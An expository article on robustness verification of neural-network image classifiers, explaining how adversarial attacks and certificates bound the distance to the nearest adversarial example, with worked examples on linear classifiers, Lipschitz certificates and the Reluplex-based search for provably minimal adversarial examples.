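# Exact robustness verification and the search for adversarial examples

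## Two bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier labels wrongly, even though it is close to one the classifier labels correctly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. The picture looks the same to a person, but an image classifier now labels it a gibbon. Since about 2013, researchers have built such inputs for image, audio and text models, and have written two kinds of program to study them. An attack searches for a wrongly labelled input near a given one. A verifier tries to prove that no such input exists within some distance of the given one, and this proof is called a certificate.

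Both programs bound the same unknown distance, from the given input to the nearest input with a different label. A successful attack gives an upper bound on this distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes attack and verification as approaches to the same goal from two sides. It adds that an attack that always finds an adversarial example when there is one would be a complete verifier, since its failure would prove that none exists.

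### Scores, distances and threat models

A classifier takes an input x, for instance a greyscale image in the form of a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each label. Its prediction is the label with the highest score. Write y for the label it predicts at x, and f_i for the score of label i. The margin at some other input x′ is then the score of the original label minus the best score among the rest:

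m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_i(x′), taken over all labels i other than y

At x itself the margin is positive. An attack succeeds when it finds a nearby x′ where the margin falls below zero.

Most of the exact methods apply to ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to every entry. Every layer but the last then passes each entry z through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(z, 0), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative numbers with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the scores are a linear function of the input, which is easy to reason about. Switching makes the analysis hard because a hundred units, each with two possible cases, allow up to 2^100 combinations.

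The literature mostly uses three measures of how close two images are. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes over all pixels, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel. For inputs with two coordinates, the points within a fixed distance of x form a diamond, a circle and a square respectively. An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

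The choice of distance is part of the threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Attackers in this literature mount evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model but not its training data or weights. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can do little more than submit queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, but work on certification usually assumes white-box access because a defender wants to know the worst case. The attacker's knowledge affects how good an attack is likely to be, but not whether a certificate is true, since a certificate covers every point in its region, whether or not an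 attacker would think to try it.

The choice of distance, however, matters a great deal. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, work out how a certificate in one distance carries over to an attacker who operates in another. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels per image, so a certificate of ℓ2 radius 1 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 1/√784, or about 0.036. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, far outside the certified region. An ℓ∞ certificate, by contrast, also covers every ℓ2 perturbation of the same radius. A small rotation of the image may fall outside both certified regions.

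### The bracket around r*

With a distance fixed, the minimum adversarial distortion of x is

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : x′ is a valid input and F(x′) ≠ F(x) }

where F(x) is the predicted label and ‖x − x′‖ the distance. In words: collect every valid input that gets a different label, measure how far each lies from x, and take the infimum, the largest number that none of those distances falls below. The definition needs an infimum because there may be no nearest such input. Imagine a classifier of single numbers that gives label A up to and including 0.5, and label B above it. Starting from 0.3, there are B inputs at distance 0.21, at 0.2001, and as near to 0.2 as anyone likes, but none at exactly 0.2. So r* is 0.2 although no adversarial example sits there. For this reason Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, ask that a sound radius be strictly smaller than r*. In computation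 the difference hardly matters.

Now suppose an attack has returned an x′ with a different label at distance d. That x′ belongs to the collection, so r* cannot exceed d. Suppose also that a certificate covers radius r. Then no member of the collection lies inside that region, so r* cannot be less than r. Together:

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ attack distance

This holds for any sound certificate and any successful attack on the same network, input and distance metric, regardless of who produced them or how. If one group publishes a certificate of radius 0.12 and another finds an adversarial example at 0.10, at least one of the results is wrong.

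A reported adversarial example is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is not. The annual competition for verification tools uses this difference in its rules, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers accept its answer if and only if the counterexample works when they run the network themselves. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

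A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for false proofs using networks trained to contain 206 known counterexamples that ordinary attacks fail to find. A verifier that certifies a region containing one of them is wrong. The test exposed bugs in three established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Of these, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took first and second place in the 2025 competition. The lower bound on the distance therefore depends on the verifier's code as well as its mathematics.

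A failed attack gives much less information than a successful one. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient in small steps inside the allowed region, can settle in a local optimum and miss a better point elsewhere, so r* may still be smaller than ε even if the attack finds nothing within ε. For example, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, point to seven defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that other researchers soon showed to be vulnerable.

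What a failed certification means depends on the verifier. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define soundness as the absence of false positives: whenever the verifier returns "robust" for x and ε, every input within ε really does get the same label. Completeness is a further property. A complete verifier, given enough time, ends every query with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", usually because it works on a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones besides. An "unknown" may come from a real adversarial example or from one of the impossible behaviours, and the output alone does not reveal which. (Some methods are sound only with high probability, say 99.9%, and the lower bound then holds with that probability.)

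The two bounds can be far apart. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the distances PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. The gap alone doesn't show which bound is loose, since r* could lie anywhere between them, so finding out requires the exact value. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computes it for other small MNIST networks, measuring the distance to a chosen wrong label. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the best certified bound was less than half the true value, so a network robust up to 0.1 would have been certified only for distances below 0.05.

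### One question, two kinds of evidence

A complete verifier decides whether any input within ε of x gets a different label. It must be able to produce either a counterexample or a proof that none exists, so the same run can end in an attack or a certificate. In the competition's file format, each specification states the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the tool must either find an input that meets them or prove that no input does.

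Equivalently, we can ask for the smallest margin within ε of x. If this minimum is positive, the label cannot change, and if it is negative, there is an adversarial example. Any point that an attack tries gives an upper bound on the minimum, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still states the problem in this form and repeats that solving it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify.

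The minimisation form, which is to find r*, can be solved with repeated yes-or-no questions. Suppose an attack has already found an adversarial example at distance 0.1, so r* lies between 0 and 0.1. A complete verifier then checks whether there is an adversarial example within 0.05. A proof that there is none raises the lower bound to 0.05, while a counterexample reduces the upper bound to its own distance, which is at most 0.05. Either result shrinks the interval by at least half, so after seven questions it is narrower than 0.001. The method works because if there is no adversarial example within 0.05, there is also none within any smaller distance, such as 0.04.

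The same binary search can use weaker tools, but it then finds a bound on r* instead of r* itself. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses an incomplete verifier and obtains the largest radius that this verifier can certify, which is a lower bound. With PGD, the search finds the smallest distance at which PGD still succeeds, which is an upper bound. *CNN-Cert* (2018) writes ρ_min for r* and ρ_cert for the certified bound, and argues for accepting ρ_cert because it is computable, though more conservative.

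### From one input to a test set

Published results usually concern a whole test set. Tjeng and colleagues define the adversarial error of a classifier as the share of test inputs for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. It includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation at all. Every successful attack proves that one more input belongs in this share, so attacks bound the adversarial error from below. Every certificate for a correct label proves that one input does not belong, so the share without a certificate is an upper bound. (For accuracy the directions flip, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.)

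For one of their MNIST classifiers, a small convolutional network trained to be certifiable, exact verification closed the gap between the bounds. With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, PGD showed that the adversarial error was at least 4.11%, and the best earlier certificates showed that it was at most 5.82%. The exact verifier, which encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, resolved every image and found an error of 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test images, the classifier got 189 wrong without any perturbation. Another 249 were open to attack, of which PGD had found 222 and missed 27. A further 144 were robust, but the earlier certificates could not prove it, so they accounted for far more of the gap here than PGD did.

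For an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the lower and upper bounds did not meet, remaining at 4.21% and 7.21%. The solver had 1,200 seconds per image and ran out of time on 300 images. A complete verifier with a time limit can leave cases undecided, as an incomplete one can, but giving it more time will settle more of them.

A relaxed verifier's bound is the correct answer to an easier problem, so once the verifier has finished, more time will not improve the bound. Only a tighter relaxation, or splitting the problem into cases, will. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports that even its most computationally intensive relaxation did not improve the bound enough to close the gap to PGD. By contrast, a binary search with a complete verifier leaves an interval whose width is a tolerance the experimenter picked, and one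 more query halves it.

### The dispute over security

The inequality is undisputed, but there is disagreement about how useful a certified radius is to someone defending a system. Mangal and colleagues consider it very useful. They argue that a defence trusted because known attacks fail lasts only until somebody finds a better attack, whereas a certificate rules out every attack that uses the perturbations it covers. They regard robustness to small ℓp perturbations as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, though they grant that real attackers need not stay within such limits.

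Cullen, Montague and colleagues answer that certification as now practised may amount to "security theater". Their main objection is that a deployed system receives unlabelled inputs, whereas an experimenter with a test set knows the true labels and can check whether a certified prediction is correct. Because r* measures only the distance to a change of prediction, an input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. They accept that a certificate guarantees the prediction won't change if an attacker stays within the certified distance, and they consider the reply that even partial protection is an improvement. But they worry that users who read "guaranteed" will drop other precautions.

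*Et Tu Certifications* argues that publishing certificates helps attackers find smaller perturbations, and that defenders should keep the certificates confidential.

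## Linear classifiers and what a radius reveals about location

Whether certificates help an attacker depends on how much a distance reveals about a location. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, where one formula gives both the certificate and the attack. Its margin is

m(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each input coordinate, w·x multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts one label where the margin is positive and the other where it is negative. The points where the margin is zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line for inputs with two coordinates and a flat hyperplane for inputs with more.

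### One formula for the certificate and the attack

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the margin at x is 10. A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and an attacker needs to lower it by 10. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets each coordinate move by at most ε, so the margin can fall by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. This certifies that the label is safe for any ε below 10/7, or about 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by 10/7 brings the margin to zero, which gives an attack the same size as the certified radius.

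Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other distances and any number of coordinates:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖_p is the size of the perturbation in the attacker's distance, and ‖w‖_q is the size of the weights in a matching "dual" norm. The inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can lower the margin, so the label cannot change while ‖δ‖_p is smaller than m(x)/‖w‖_q. For every w there is also a perturbation that turns the inequality into an equality. Pointing it against w gives an attack of exactly that size, so r* = m(x)/‖w‖_q. For w = (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the three usual distances give:

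| Distance | Dual norm of w | r* | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest weight: 4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: 5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | sum of the weights: 7 | 10/7 | (−10/7, −10/7) |

If any weights are negative, the first and last rows use their absolute values. Each perturbation ends on the boundary, and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

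In the ℓ2 case, the attack moves x to the boundary along the perpendicular. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, writes this perturbation as −m(x)w/‖w‖². *DeepFool* (2015) extends the attack to any differentiable classifier. It approximates the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new input until the label changes. As with other attacks, the distance it finds is only an upper bound on r*.

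*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) handles linear classifiers with more than two labels by computing one such distance for every competing label and taking the smallest. It also accounts for the limits on pixel values, which the formula ignores. Suppose that x = (3, 1) in the example and that coordinates cannot be negative. The ℓ2 attack would end at (1.8, −0.6), which is not a valid input. The shortest valid attack lowers the second coordinate by 1, which reduces the margin by 4, and the first by 2, which removes the remaining 6. This perturbation has length √5, or about 2.24, so the certificate of 2 is still true but no longer exact. Hein and Andriushchenko find the nearest valid attack by sorting the coordinates according to when they hit their limits, which takes little time even for large images.

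### From exact radii to an attack

For a linear classifier, anyone who can compute the radius also knows w, and therefore the direction of the attack. Now suppose the classifier is arbitrary and we know only that r*(x) = 2 under the ℓ2 distance. The nearest input with a different label lies on the sphere of radius 2 around x, or arbitrarily close to it, but we can't tell from this number where on the sphere to look.

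Exact radii at other inputs supply the missing direction. Let z be the nearest boundary point to x, and move x a distance t straight towards z. The new input is r*(x) − t from z, so its radius is at most that. It cannot be smaller either, because moving an input by t changes its distance to any fixed set by at most t. So the radius falls by exactly t, the fastest possible rate. The gradient of r*, written ∇r*, points in the direction in which r* rises fastest, so it points directly away from z and has length 1. Starting at x and going a distance r*(x) against the gradient leads to

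z = x − r*(x)∇r*(x)

In the linear example, the gradient is w/‖w‖ = (0.6, 0.8) and the radius is 2, which gives the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) again.

The formula applies only when a single boundary point is nearest to the input. On a number line with boundaries at −1 and 1, an input at 0 is equally close to both. The radius shrinks whichever way the input moves, so it has no gradient there. Such inputs are rare, and a small random nudge will almost always avoid them.

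An attacker without a formula for r* can estimate its gradient from d + 1 radii, where d is the number of coordinates. In the example, the radius at x is 2. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 increases the margin to 10.3 and the radius to 2.06, and raising the second instead gives a radius of 2.08. Dividing the increases in radius by 0.1 gives 0.6 and 0.8, the two entries of the gradient. If the boundary is curved, these estimates are slightly off because the nudged inputs may have different nearest points. Smaller nudges reduce the error. The attacker can then move from x against the gradient, slightly further than r*(x), and run the network to check that the label has changed.

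For an MNIST image, this takes 785 radii. An oracle for exact radii is therefore an attack, even if it never outputs a counterexample.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, prove a version of this result for classifiers whose score is the signed distance to the boundary. For these classifiers, a single gradient step is guaranteed to reach the boundary. They do not regard this as a weakness and suggest that it may make the model easier to interpret. This is reasonable under the previous section's threat model, since knowing the direction saves the attacker computation but the perturbation must still be as large as r*.

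### Why loose radii can mislead

The argument fails when the certified radius is smaller than r*. The gap between the two can vary between inputs, and the attacker sees only the slope of the certified radius, which is the slope of r* minus the slope of the gap.

A verifier might certify a radius of 1.20 at x in the linear example, 1.05 after the nudge to the first coordinate and 1.28 after the nudge to the second. All three certificates are true, since the exact radii are 2, 2.06 and 2.08. But the slopes calculated from the certified radii are −1.5 and 0.8, so the attacker would raise the first coordinate and lower the second in the ratio 1.5 to 0.8. A step of (1.5, −0.8) increases the margin by 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3, which takes the input further from the boundary.

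However, looseness does not always hide the direction. If every certified radius were exactly half of r*, both slopes would be halved and the gradient would point the same way. Whether looseness hides the direction depends on how evenly it is spread over neighbouring inputs, which soundness does not constrain. A verifier that certified a radius of zero everywhere would be sound but would reveal nothing.

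### What an excluded ball is worth

An attacker can still use a certificate to rule out places to search, which is part of the advantage Cullen and colleagues see in access to certificates. How much this helps depends on how the attacker searches.

An attacker who picks random points from a ball of radius R around x, and then learns that a certificate covers radius R/2, can exclude only a fraction (1/2)^d of the ball, because volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of the radius. This fraction is a quarter in two dimensions, but 2^−784, or about one part in 10^236, for an MNIST image with 784 coordinates. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so a certificate for an MNIST image would have to cover about 99.9% of the search radius to exclude half the ball.

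Few attackers would search like this, though. With white-box access, they can take a direction from the gradient of the margin and then choose how far to move along it. On a line from x to the surface of the ball, the same certificate rules out half of the possible distances. This is a modest saving, and the Certification Aware Attack uses certificates in this way to set the lengths of its steps.

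Knowing the direction helps an attacker far more than knowing the radius. For a linear classifier with 784 inputs, a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length along w (√784 = 28). An attacker who follows it would have to travel about 28 times r* to reach the boundary, if it leads towards the boundary at all. This fits the observation in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

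### Certificates from a bound on the slope

The linear certificate divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can fall. The same method works for other classifiers if we have an upper bound on this rate. For example, if the margin at x is 10 and a perturbation of length 1 can never lower it by more than 5, reaching zero takes a perturbation of length at least 2. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the distance its input moves, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. If the margin m is K-Lipschitz, the certified radius at x is m(x)/K.

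Brau and colleagues state the certificate for a network whose whole list of scores is L-Lipschitz under the ℓ2 distance:

certified radius = m(x) / (√2 · L)

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls while its closest rival rises by the same amount. If the score vector moves a distance s, each changes by s/√2, so the gap between them shrinks by √2 · s. Once L is known, producing a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

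Finding a good L is the hard part. Béthune and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound that is easy to compute, but the bound can be too large because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 100 and the certificate is a hundred times too small. For deep networks, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* found that certificates from such products were close to zero.

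Hein and Andriushchenko obtained larger radii from local bounds. They bound the slope of the margin only within some distance R of the input and divide the margin by this bound. The margin may fall faster beyond R, so they take the smaller of this quotient and R as the certified radius, then search for the R that makes this radius largest. On networks with a single hidden layer, the local certificates were on average about 1.4 to 8 times as large as the global ones, depending on the dataset and training method.

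Another option is to build the network so that L is known in advance. If no layer can stretch any vector, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, and training can focus on enlarging the margins. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with a standard one, a ResNet-56, on one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The ResNet's margin was 10.2 but fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if the slope is also known. A small Lipschitz constant isn't enough on its own either. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves every label and every r* unchanged.

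The certificate is sound only if L is at least as large as the true constant. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest stretch factor, approaches it from below. Stopping the method early therefore underestimates L and produces radii that are too large. They also note that the attention layers in standard transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

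### When the slope bound is exact

A Lipschitz certificate equals r* when the margin falls at the maximum rate all the way to the nearest boundary point, as it always does in a linear classifier. In other classifiers, the certificate is smaller than r* if the margin falls more slowly anywhere along the way.

For two labels, the ideal score is the signed distance function, which is r* with a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves directly that this function is 1-Lipschitz for any binary classifier, however complicated the boundary. Exact Lipschitz certificates therefore exist in principle for all binary classifiers, but finding the ideal score for an existing network requires computing r* at every input, which brings back the difficulty of exact verification.

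Some researchers instead train a new network whose score approximates a signed distance. Boczko and Young proposed classifying with such functions in *The Signed Distance Function*, and reported half as many errors on average as standard support vector machines on linear test problems. To show that a 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary, Béthune and colleagues trained a network under that constraint to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at many scales. If the layers enforce the constraint strictly, the certificates stay sound even where the slope falls short of the ideal, though they are then smaller than r*.

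### Certificates at two or more inputs

Two certificates together can reveal something that neither does alone. Suppose x has a certificate of radius r for label A, and x′ has one of radius r′ for label B. If the two balls overlapped, an input in the overlap would need both labels. So they cannot overlap, and

‖x − x′‖ ≥ r + r′

In the linear example, an input with radius 2 on one side of the boundary and an input with radius 3 on the other are at least 5 apart, and exactly 5 if they lie directly opposite each other.

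The inequality limits how large certificates can be. If two inputs with different labels are 1 apart, no sound verifier can certify a radius of 0.6 for both. It also limits an attacker who wants a valid certificate for a wrong label (a spoofed certificate). If the original image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker wants the altered image to have the same radius, the altered image must lie at least 1 away, twice as far as the original certificate alone would require.

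A certificate at an adversarial example can also help an attacker find a closer one. If x′ is at distance 3 from x and has a certified radius of 0.8 for its wrong label, then every input within 0.8 of x′ gets that label. The attacker can move 0.8 back towards x and still have an adversarial example, now at distance 2.2.

*Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the certificate at an input x by using the certificate of a neighbouring input x₂ with the same label. Suppose x has a certified radius of 0.50, and x₂, at distance 0.10, has a radius of 0.65. Any point within 0.55 of x is within 0.65 of x₂, so x has a valid radius of 0.55. In general, the new radius is r₂ − ‖x₂ − x‖, and the method uses gradients to search for the x₂ that maximises it. The method can only help when the original certificate is loose, because exact radii at two inputs never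 differ by more than the distance between the inputs.

A third ball can enlarge the radius again if it covers the point on the second ball's surface that is closest to x. The closest uncovered points then form a ring where the two surfaces meet. Enlarging the radius further would require covering the whole ring, which takes a number of balls that grows exponentially with the dimension. The limits on pixel values allow one more gain, because no attack can lie on a part of a ball's surface outside the valid range.

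Cullen and colleagues tested the method with randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input. The standard smoothing radius is the largest provable from the vote shares at x alone, and the search can exceed it by using votes at other inputs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the search improved more than 80% of the certificates, by about 5% on average. Computing the standard radius took 0.12 seconds per image, while the fastest search took 1.13 seconds and the slowest took 7.95 seconds. Each smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, and choosing the largest of many raises that chance unless the confidence level allows for the number of inputs tried.

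## Reluplex and the provably closest adversarial example

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the nearest point on the decision boundary. A ReLU network has no such formula, but its scores are linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so a solver can search for the nearest adversarial example case by case. Carlini and colleagues did this in 2017 by repeatedly calling Reluplex, a complete verifier. They wanted to know how close an ordinary attack comes to finding the nearest adversarial example, and whether a well-known defence pushes adversarial examples further away.

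### How Reluplex answers a query

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests its verifier on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. A query sets limits on a network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier determines whether any input meets them all. To look for an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance δ of an image, the query keeps every pixel within δ of its original value and requires a chosen wrong label to get the highest score. If a solution exists, Reluplex returns it as the adversarial example. Otherwise, no image within δ of the original gets the chosen label.

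Without the ReLUs, the query would be a list of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method solves efficiently. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits and moves it back, adjusting others to compensate. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can be adjusted to move it closer to them, there is no solution.

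Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the number that enters the unit and one for the number that leaves it. It lets their trial values temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs the violations as it goes. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x and two ReLUs. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of what the units return. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex proceeds as follows:

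1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must be the sum of what the two units return, so Reluplex raises the first unit's result to 0.5.
3. The first unit now turns 0 into 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises the number entering the unit to 0.5.
4. That number must equal x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The number entering the second unit must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. The unit's result is already 0, as the rule requires.

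All conditions now hold, and x = 0.5 answers the query. Reluplex never had to decide in advance whether either unit was active.

Suppose instead that x is at most 0.4. The first unit then returns at most 0.4 and the second returns 0, so the output cannot reach 0.5. Reluplex derives such limits during the search, and a contradiction between them proves that no solution exists.

Repairing one unit can break another, so the repairs might never end. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases: either the unit's input is at least zero and passes through unchanged, or it is at most zero and the unit returns 0. The unit is linear in both cases. If one case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex tries the other. If every case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex has proved that no solution exists.

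Splitting on all 300 units would create up to 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the derived limits settled all the others. But the problem is NP-complete, and large regions can take a very long time to verify. For one aircraft input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no adversarial example existed within 0.01, but about four hours to prove it for 0.1.

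Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. Katz and colleagues check the accumulated error but acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee that the proofs are sound.

### From verifier to attack

Carlini and colleagues start each search with an adversarial example from an existing attack, which two researchers, Carlini and Wagner, had published earlier that year. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradient descent to look for an x′ that minimises

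‖x − x′‖ + c · g(x′)

where g(x′) is the amount by which the target label's score falls short of the highest other score, and zero once the target label has caught up. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label compared with staying close to x.

The program then runs the binary search described earlier, with Reluplex as the verifier and the distance of this first example as the upper bound. It stops when the two bounds are less than 0.001 apart and returns the closest adversarial example found. "Provably minimal" means within 0.001 of the minimum distance for one chosen wrong label. To get r* for an image, one must take the smallest result over all nine wrong labels.

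The search needs fewer queries when it starts from a closer adversarial example. On Carlini and colleagues' ordinary network, the average ℓ∞ starting distance was 0.063, which takes six halvings. The average ℓ1 starting distance was 7.55, which takes 13. Each ℓ1 query is also harder, because Reluplex has no built-in absolute value. They write |z| as ReLU(2z) − z, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that otherwise has fewer than 100.

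The experiment used ten MNIST images, with nine wrong labels for each, and two versions of a small fully connected network. The first version had ordinary training and reached 97% accuracy. The second had adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it to label the resulting images correctly. Each version was tested with two distance measures, which made four groups of 90 runs. The table covers only the runs that finished.

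| Network and distance | Runs finished | Average distance, Carlini-Wagner | Average distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% figure because it comes from only six runs. For ℓ∞, they conclude that the attack came within about 12% of the optimum on average. Madry and colleagues, who developed this form of adversarial training, had hypothesized that attacks using only gradients are about as good as any others, and Carlini and colleagues take the ℓ∞ result as support for this.

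### The runs that did not finish

Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was close by, so the 12% describes the easier cases. On the ordinary network, the 38 finished ℓ∞ runs started from an average distance of 0.042, while the average over all 90 was 0.063. The other 52 must therefore have started from an average of about 0.078, nearly twice as far away. The other three groups show the same pattern. It is strongest for the six finished ℓ1 runs, which started from an average of 1.94, compared with about 8 for the rest.

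Carlini and colleagues also report averages over all 90 runs, using the closest example found before time ran out. The improvement for ℓ∞ on the ordinary network falls to 6.0%. Reluplex might have found closer examples with more time, so the lower figure doesn't show that the attack did better on the hard cases.

The pattern is reversed between the two networks. The adversarially trained network had adversarial examples several times further away, yet Reluplex finished more than twice as many ℓ∞ runs on it. Carlini and colleagues suspected this was because fewer of its ReLUs switched between the original image and the adversarial example, but they counted, found no significant difference, and left the question open.

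### Why gradient descent missed the optimum

Many individual runs had large errors that the averages don't show. In these runs, the exact example was 30% or 40% closer than the one from the attack, so the attack's distance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the true minimum. The errors also clustered by image. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the attack's, depending on the target label.

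Carlini and colleagues blame local optima, the weakness of gradient attacks described earlier. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent at first moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most target labels.

Carlini and colleagues then moved the starting point slightly from the original image towards the exact solution, and gradient descent converged to that solution. Random steps before the descent did not help much, as one would expect in 784 dimensions. The attack could therefore reach the optimum, but only from the right starting point. As in the linear case, the direction mattered more than the distance, and an attacker could not have found the right direction without first getting the exact solution from the solver.

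### What adversarial training achieved

When a defence makes known attacks fail, the nearest adversarial examples may be further away than before, or they may be just as close but harder to find using gradients. Comparing the exact distances with and without the defence can show which explanation is correct.

Reluplex finished the ℓ∞ search on both networks for 35 combinations of image and target label. For these, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 without the defence to 0.165 with it, an increase of about 320%. (Carlini and colleagues report an improvement of 423%, which is the new value as a percentage of the old.) The distortion found by the attack exceeded the minimum by a similar average on both networks, 12.3% and 11.2%, so there is no sign that the defence worked by making the attack worse at finding close adversarial examples.

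The result holds against any future attack, but only for these networks, these 35 combinations and the ℓ∞ distance. In 7 of the 35, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. The 35 were also mostly cases where the ordinary network was especially weak. Over all 90 combinations, adversarial training raised the average distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of about 3.5. Attack distances cannot prove that robustness increased, but they suggest that the factor of 4.2 is somewhat high for the whole set.

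Carlini and colleagues hoped that small experiments could also screen defences meant for larger networks, since a defence that fails on a large dataset probably fails on a small one too. Such tests can expose a bad defence, but a defence's success on a network with 24 units per hidden layer is weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

### Exact examples as a yardstick

In a 2019 survey, Xu and colleagues call the method the "ground truth attack" and note that it is slow and does not scale to large networks. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues soon did the same job faster. The 2017 numbers are therefore mainly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to judge attacks by comparing them with exact solutions.

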